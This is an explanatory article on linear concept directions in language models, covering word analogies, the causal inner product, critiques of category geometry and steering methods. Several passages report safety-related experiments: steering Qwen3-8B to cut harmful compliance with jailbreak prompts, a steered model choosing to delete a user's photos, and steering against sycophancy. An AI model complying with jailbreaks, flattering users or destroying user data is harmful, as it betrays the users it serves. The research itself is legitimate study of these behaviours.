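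The directions could also change what models wrote. Scherbakov and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, and steered it away from directions linked to harmful answers. Its score for harmful compliance fell from 0.53 to 0.08. Random directions of matched size lowered the score to 0.38, so about a third of the improvement didn't require the right concept. In Llama 3.1, the chosen directions reduced the score from 0.34 to 0.20, while random ones had almost no effect. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a high reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction, so it is evidence for a concept rather than proof.

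### A concept without an opposite

Pain is harder to isolate this way, because the absence of pain isn't the same as calm or happiness. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe kinds of pain, such as injury, grief and humiliation. The other five are either neutral or share something with pain, as fear, anger and ordinary bodily sensations do. The pain direction is the average for the pain categories minus the average for the others, and they extracted it from 25 models.

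They warn that such contrasts can pick up large patterns unrelated to the concept. They therefore find the directions along which the control sentences vary most, as many as it takes to cover half the variation, and remove these from the result. In Khan and colleagues' smaller model, a single direction accounted for over 99% of the variation among neutral texts. Removing it from the emotion directions raised the cosine between their good–bad contrast and the sentiment direction for tweets from 0.08 to 0.72.

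The pain direction passed several demanding tests. It placed sentences about painless injuries well below sentences about pain, but still above the other controls, so it partly reflects injury. Tagliabue and colleagues also built the same direction from fixed word vectors, a comparison missing from the study of antonym scales in Llama. The word-vector version separated pain from the controls fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88, but it did not respond more to a user insulting or bullying the model than to a user describing their own suffering, as the direction in the language models did. When the researchers rewrote the insults so that users aimed them at themselves, with nearly the same words, the response in the language models fell by about half.

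Whether the pain direction is distinct from the fear direction depends on what the researchers subtract. The cosine between the two was only 0.12 when the controls subtracted from pain included fear, but subtracting fear itself makes them less similar. When the researchers built both directions against neutral sentences, the cosine was 0.58. The same change raised the pain direction's cosine with negative emotion from 0.21 to 0.77.

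Another reason to doubt the name "pain" is that, of 21 kinds of conversation, those in which a user described physical pain scored lowest, below casual chat. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that physical pain is the least central kind of pain in the models' representations. From the scores across all the conversations, they argue that the direction responds to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering the model observes in the user. The direction might equally represent hostility towards whoever speaks next, and they acknowledge that their tests don't settle whose pain it would be.

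A fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model then had to press one of two buttons. With the pain direction added, it chose to delete a user's photos rather than turn on a lamp 83% of the time, compared with 10% with a sadness direction, 8% with random directions and 0% without steering. In a larger check, on each of four such choices, at most five of 100 random directions matched the pain direction. But when the harmful buttons were also described as relieving the model's pain, 22 of the 100 did as well or better overall. The formula for p-values used with randomised networks gives at most 0.06 for each choice in the first case and about 0.23 for the second.

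The choices don't look like an attempt to escape pain. Steering made the model less likely to press a button that offered relief with no downside, from 86% to 56%. On about half of the prompts in another test, the model named the harmful button both when asked which was better and when asked which was worse.

Tagliabue and colleagues also tested the model without adding anything to its hidden states, in conversations where the user insulted or dismissed it. Such conversations activate the direction naturally, but the model never chose the harmful button in 560 trials. The steering experiment therefore shows the effect that a large artificial change to the hidden states can have, but the direction may have little influence on the model's ordinary choices.

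## King and queen: what the difference between two words stands for

Researchers build directions for sentiment or pain from dozens or hundreds of examples, but the idea behind them became famous through just four words. In word embeddings such as Word2Vec,

king − man + woman ≈ queen

This is the same as saying that queen − king ≈ woman − man, so either difference could serve as a direction for gender.

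Such analogies work less often than the example suggests. To test one, a program does the arithmetic and picks the word whose vector is closest to the result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which GloVe got 75% of the answers right on one set of analogies but under 30% on a larger set called BATS.

The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea from word embeddings to neural networks in general. It holds that a network represents concepts as directions in the space of its hidden states. By December 2025, the survey had counted 612 papers that use the phrase, 447 of them from that year, but the phrase doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

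### Three meanings of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same. They specify each concept with pairs of words that are supposed to differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). Changing English to French is not separable from changing English to Russian, since a word can't become both French and Russian.

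They then distinguish three claims about a concept:

- *Subspace*: the differences between the words in each pair all point in the same direction.
- *Measurement*: a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers predicts the concept, such as whether the next word will be French.
- *Intervention*: adding some vector to the hidden state changes the concept without changing any concept separable from it.

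At the last layer, the first claim implies the second. If h is the hidden state and w is a word's row of weights, then

log[P(queen) ÷ P(king)] = h · (w_queen − w_king)

This is the logit gap from the occupation classifier, with words in place of occupations. If all the male–female pairs differ in the same direction, that direction measures the model's preference for the female word in every pair, up to a scaling factor. Park and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on hidden states might confuse gender with language if French texts were mostly about men, but the difference between "king" and "queen" would not depend on that imbalance.

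Intervention generally needs a different vector. Here are four words with invented weights:

| Word | Weights | Change in logit after adding (1, 0) to h | Change after adding (1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| roi | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| reine | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The difference between the male and female word is (1, 0) in both languages. But adding (1, 0) to the hidden state also favours French, because it raises the score of "roi" as much as that of "queen". Adding (1, −1) raises the scores of both female words by 1 and leaves those of both male words unchanged, so it changes only gender.

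### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines which vectors count as being at right angles. By the usual rule, the dot product that also gives the logits, gender (1, 0) and language (1, 1) are not at right angles in the example, although they are separable. A causal inner product is one that puts all separable concepts at right angles. Park and colleagues propose

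⟨a, b⟩ = a · (Cov⁻¹ b)

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the word weights, which records how their entries vary together across the vocabulary. Multiplying a word difference by Cov⁻¹ also gives the vector needed for intervention. In the example, it turns (1, 0) into (4, −4), which points in the same direction as (1, −1).

Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the word vectors, which makes them vary equally in every direction. Park and colleagues justify it by assuming that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary, so knowing that a randomly chosen word is French does little to help predict its gender. Several inner products fit this assumption, and Park and colleagues choose the simplest.

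They need a special rule because a model's behaviour doesn't determine the ordinary angles between its word vectors. Someone could multiply all the word vectors by an invertible matrix A and compensate in the hidden states, so that

(A⁻ᵀh) · (Aw) = h · w

Every probability would stay the same, but most angles would change. So two models could behave identically even if the directions for gender and language were at right angles in only one of them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, each with a different rule for which representations count as the same.

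### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues used word pairs to test the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on 27 concepts, including verb endings, plurals, gender, capital cities and translations between languages. Many pairs came from BATS, the collection on which GloVe had done badly, and ChatGPT wrote others. Each word had to be a single token, which excluded "princess" because LLaMA-2 splits it into "prin" and "cess". This left 63 pairs for plurals, 11 for gender and only four for possessive pronouns such as "he" and "his".

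One test measured how far the difference between the words in each pair pointed in the average direction of the other pairs for the same concept. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs lined up much better than 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". This test is easier than solving analogies because a pair only has to point roughly the right way, without leading to the right word.

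The test is good evidence that the pairs have something in common, but comparing them with random pairs can't show what it is, because any list of pairs with a consistent difference would do better than random ones. The list for "frequent" and "infrequent" includes "bad" and "terrible", which also differ in strength. If the rarer word is also the stronger one in many of these pairs, the direction will partly represent strength.

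In a test of measurement, the French–Spanish direction separated hidden states from French Wikipedia from those from Spanish Wikipedia, while the male–female direction did not. This evidence goes beyond the word lists because the hidden states came from ordinary text.

The intervention test used 15 unfinished sentences that LLaMA-2 would complete with "king", such as "Long live the". In that sentence, adding the gender vector to the last hidden state made "Queen" the most likely next word, and adding a larger multiple of the vector made it "queen". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the largest multiples made it "woman". The vector raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not affect the choice between "king" and "King".

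These 15 sentences provide less evidence than they seem to. If the researchers add a vector v, the log-ratio of "queen" to "king" changes by

v · (w_queen − w_king)

This formula doesn't include the sentence, so the change is the same in all 15 sentences. The paper describes leaving pairs out only for the first test, so "king" and "queen" may have been among the pairs used to build the vector that favoured "queen". Like any last-layer test, the experiment can't show how earlier layers determine whether a sentence is about a man or a woman.

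### Gender, first letters or playing cards?

The method depends on pairs that differ in only one respect, but "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the first letter also changes from "k" to "q", and that the queen is the next playing card below the king. The words alone don't determine which of these differences the vector represents.

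Averaging over several pairs reduces some of these differences. Suppose each column below is one entry of the difference between two word vectors. The numbers are invented, and real entries don't have such neat meanings.

| Pair | Gender | First letter | Card rank | Rarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| king → queen | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| man → woman | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| uncle → aunt | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
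| Average | 2 | 0 | −0.33 | 1 |

The first letters change in unrelated ways, so they cancel out. Card rank affects only one pair, so averaging reduces it to a third of its size, and with 11 pairs it would shrink to an eleventh. But the female word is rarer in every pair here, so averaging does not reduce the effect of rarity, and adding similar pairs would not remove it. A researcher would have to add pairs in which the female word is more common, such as "widower" and "widow". If that pair had a rarity of −3, the average would be 0.

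The same limitation affects antonym scales, whose pairs can share differences besides the one the scale is named for. It also explains why agreement among pairs, which Park and colleagues measured, can't establish what a direction means, since pairs that share an unwanted difference will agree even more closely.

Nguyen and Leng's other objection is that many concepts have no suitable pair. "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single word in it makes it so. They therefore compare the hidden states of contrasting prompts, scale each difference to length 1 and add them up:

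direction = Σᵢ dᵢ ÷ ‖dᵢ‖

The scaling stops one unusually large difference from dominating the sum. A prompt also supplies context, so "king" in a sentence about a coronation is unlikely to mean a card. However, the sum keeps any difference that all the prompt pairs share, such as one in length or tone.

### Nonsense concepts with the same geometry

"Animal" has no opposite either. In a later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for a vector that gives every animal word the same positive score and every other word a score of zero. Pushing a model towards "animal" shouldn't make it prefer mammals to birds, so they predicted that the animal vector would be at right angles to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. They also predicted that it would be at right angles to the mammal vector minus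 the animal vector, and that categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile would form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions). Plots of word vectors from Google's Gemma-2B seemed to confirm these predictions.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the original code with groups of unrelated words, including one with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". These groups also produced right angles and simplices. Animal categories did too, even when the researchers replaced Gemma's word vectors with random ones.

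They give two reasons for this. One is that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to right angles. The cosine between two of them averages 0, with a standard deviation of

1 ÷ √(number of dimensions)

Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so the cosines between random vectors have a spread of only about 0.02 around zero. Simplices arise by chance just as easily, because in a small set of random points in so many dimensions, a point almost never falls inside the shape formed by the others.

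The other reason is whitening, which makes word vectors closer to perpendicular. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all its word vectors exactly perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues imagine a vocabulary of six letters, in which they call "a", "b" and "c" bleggs and the others rubes. Once the letters' vectors are perpendicular, any hierarchy invented for them will have the predicted right angles. Gemma has far more words than dimensions, so the effect is only approximate.

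They also tested emotions, expecting opposites to point in opposite directions, but found that words for joy were nearly unrelated to the direction for sadness. Their claim that this makes it impossible to steer both ways seems too strong. If sadness is (1, 0) and joy is (0, 1), adding (−1, 1) raises joy and lowers sadness, and subtracting it does the reverse. The right angle only means that subtracting sadness doesn't by itself produce joy, which is reasonable, since a text that isn't sad needn't be joyful.

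### What the challenge means for each paper

Golechha and colleagues criticize both papers, but their criticism weakens the later one much more. The word-pair paper's main result is that "king" and "queen" differ in nearly the same direction as other male–female pairs. Such agreement is less likely by chance in high dimensions, and the 100,000 random pairs already provided a baseline for it. The separation of French from Spanish text doesn't depend on right angles either.

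The challenge does undermine one part of the word-pair paper. Park and colleagues found that the directions for most of their 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, and they took this as evidence that the inner product respects meaning. But directions for nonsense concepts would probably be nearly perpendicular too. The exceptions are more interesting, since concepts involving verbs overlapped with one another, as did translations between related pairs of languages.

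Some of that overlap may come from using the same French words in both differences. Suppose the vectors for "ami", "Freund" and "amigo" have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The French–German and French–Spanish differences both subtract "ami", and this alone gives them a cosine of 0.5. A fair test would use a separate list of French words for each translation.

The later paper's main predictions were right angles and simplices. Because these also appear in nonsense categories, the original plots were hardly evidence for the theory, although this doesn't show that the theory is false.

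### The reply with shuffled words

Park and colleagues accepted that they needed better baselines and added several to the later paper. They used 593 categories of nouns from WordNet, which arranges words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest, for which the theory predicts a score of 1. The average scores were close to 1 with Gemma's real vectors but close to 0 after they randomly reassigned the vectors to words. This is strong evidence that words in the same category share something in Gemma that words in a nonsense category would not.

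They also tested whether the vector for a parent category, such as "animal", is at right angles to the difference between the child and parent vectors. The cosine was near 0, as predicted. When they replaced the parent with a random category, the cosine was far from 0. They took this to rule out high dimension as the explanation for the right angles.

This control is weaker than it looks. If c is the child's vector and r is an unrelated vector, then

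(c − r) · r = c · r − r · r

In a high-dimensional space, c · r is close to 0, but r · r is the squared length of r, so it can't be close to 0. If the vectors have equal length, the cosine between c − r and r is about −0.71 whatever the words mean. Lee and colleagues make the same objection in their survey.

Shuffling the vectors is a better control, but at first it gave right angles too. Park explained in an online reply to the critics that, after shuffling, the child category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent would contain the same words plus some others. That overlap alone produces a right angle.

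A small example shows why. Suppose four animal words have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and a category's vector is the average of its words. With the words in the order "dog", "cat", "wren", "gull", the vectors are

animal = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

mammal = (½, ½, 0, 0)

mammal − animal = (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼)

The dot product of the first and last vectors is 0. Replacing "dog" with "sandwich" would change nothing. But if the animal vector were estimated without "cat", it would be (⅓, 0, ⅓, ⅓), and its cosine with the new difference would be about −0.41.

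Park and colleagues used this to improve the test. They estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so the parent no longer included all the child's words. The cosine fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 with the real ones. Mammals resemble one another, so an animal vector estimated without "cat" still reflects what "cat" shares with "dog". This result counters the claim that the right angles come only from whitening and high dimension.

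The shuffled control doesn't show where the structure comes from, because shuffling also destroys any pattern due to word counts. Nava and Wyart found that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often, and that this predicts that vectors should separate broad categories before narrower ones. They observed this order in both Word2Vec and Gemma's word vectors. Gemma's categories may therefore be real even without the exact right angles that the theory proposes.

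Park and colleagues' intervention results also show that the right angles are approximate. Adding the plant–animal direction raised the log-ratio of animal words to plant words by 5.13 on average. The log-ratio between mammal and reptile words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so some individual mammal–reptile pairs must have shifted noticeably.

### Separating "bank" from "treasury"

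The ambiguity of a word pair is harder to ignore when the words are close in meaning, because "bank" and "treasury" share most of their meaning and "bank" can also mean the side of a river. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) replaces each word with a list of clues, as in a guessing game. The clues for "bank" might be "money", "finance", "teller" and "account", and those for "treasury" might be "money", "finance", "bonds" and "reserve". The contribution of the shared clues, "money" and "finance", should largely cancel when the program subtracts one hidden state from the other.

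GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words. Filters removed lists that gave the answer away, differed too much in length or nearly repeated another list, which usually left about 130 pairs. The direction is the average difference between the hidden states at the end of the two prompts. Wang and colleagues added this direction to layer 11 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B while the model completed sentences.

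The experiment covered 15 target words, each with one neighbour to steer away from. GPT-4o scored the completions from 0 (no improvement) to 2 (a clear shift to the target's meaning). Damage was measured as the increase in perplexity. The comparison method subtracted the input embeddings of the two words.

| Sentence leads towards | Clues, score | Clues, damage | Embeddings, score | Embeddings, damage |
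| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target ("bank") | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| Neighbour ("treasury") | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.71 |
| Unrelated word | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

Llama completed one sentence, "The government moved public reserves to the", with "treasury for safekeeping". With the clue direction it wrote "bank for safekeeping". With the embedding direction it wrote "bank of the river, away from the rising flood", which contains the right word, "bank", but not in its financial sense.

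The second row matters most, since a sentence that already leads to "bank" needs little steering. A score of 1 means a partial shift, so a score of 0.66 means the clues often failed to produce a clear change. The clue directions also come from a middle layer, while the embeddings come from before the first layer, so the comparison changes two things at once. A fairer baseline would subtract the hidden states of "bank" and "treasury" at layer 11, ideally in sentences about money. Without that baseline, the experiment doesn't show how much the clues contribute.

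The hidden states also come from just before the model predicts a word, so the direction might represent predicting the word "bank" and have little to do with financial institutions. One could check whether it also makes the model more likely to predict "bank" in a sentence about fishing from a river, which it shouldn't do if it represents the financial sense.

A direction towards "bank" built with "treasury" did not reliably work on sentences that led to "lender". Wang and colleagues therefore averaged five directions towards "bank", each built with a different neighbour. For the three targets they show, the cosines between such directions were only around 0.3 to 0.4, so the direction for "bank" depends heavily on which neighbour is used. Averaging raised the score on neighbours from 0.66 to 0.79. The average scored 0.59 on neighbours not used to build it, compared with 0.23 on unrelated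 sentences, so it captures something that distinguishes "bank" from several related words.

Wang and colleagues also tested clue lists on behaviours, contrasting clues for "honest" with clues for "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep". When users made leading claims, the score for honest answers rose from 0.39 to 1.54. But the model also disagreed more with users who said something reasonable, with the score rising from 0.12 to 0.30. Wang and colleagues call these results preliminary, and people had to choose the contrasting words, but clue lists may help with concepts that have no natural word pair.

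### How much of the hypothesis has support?

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are represented as directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and others arrange numbers along a spiral. The weak version has plenty of support, including the results on gender and sentiment, but it is almost impossible to refute, because any feature for which no direction is found can be counted as an exception.

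The survey concludes that whether the hypothesis is true in general is not a well-defined question. A testable claim must specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and whether the feature is merely present in the hidden state or the model also uses it.

Naming the layer matters because Park and colleagues' mathematics applies only to the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. AutoLexSteer's best layer was about a third of the way through the model. Nobody has fully explained this mismatch, and results about "king" and "queen" at the last layer don't guarantee that subtracting hidden states will work at other layers.

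Whether a model represents a relation linearly also seems to depend on how often the related words occur together in its training data. In one study that Lee and colleagues describe, two language models had linear representations of common relations, such as that between a country and its capital, but not of relations whose words rarely appeared together, such as that between a company and its chief executive.

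Even for a single model and layer, what a contrast reveals can depend on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white ones in its hidden states with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when they distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's.
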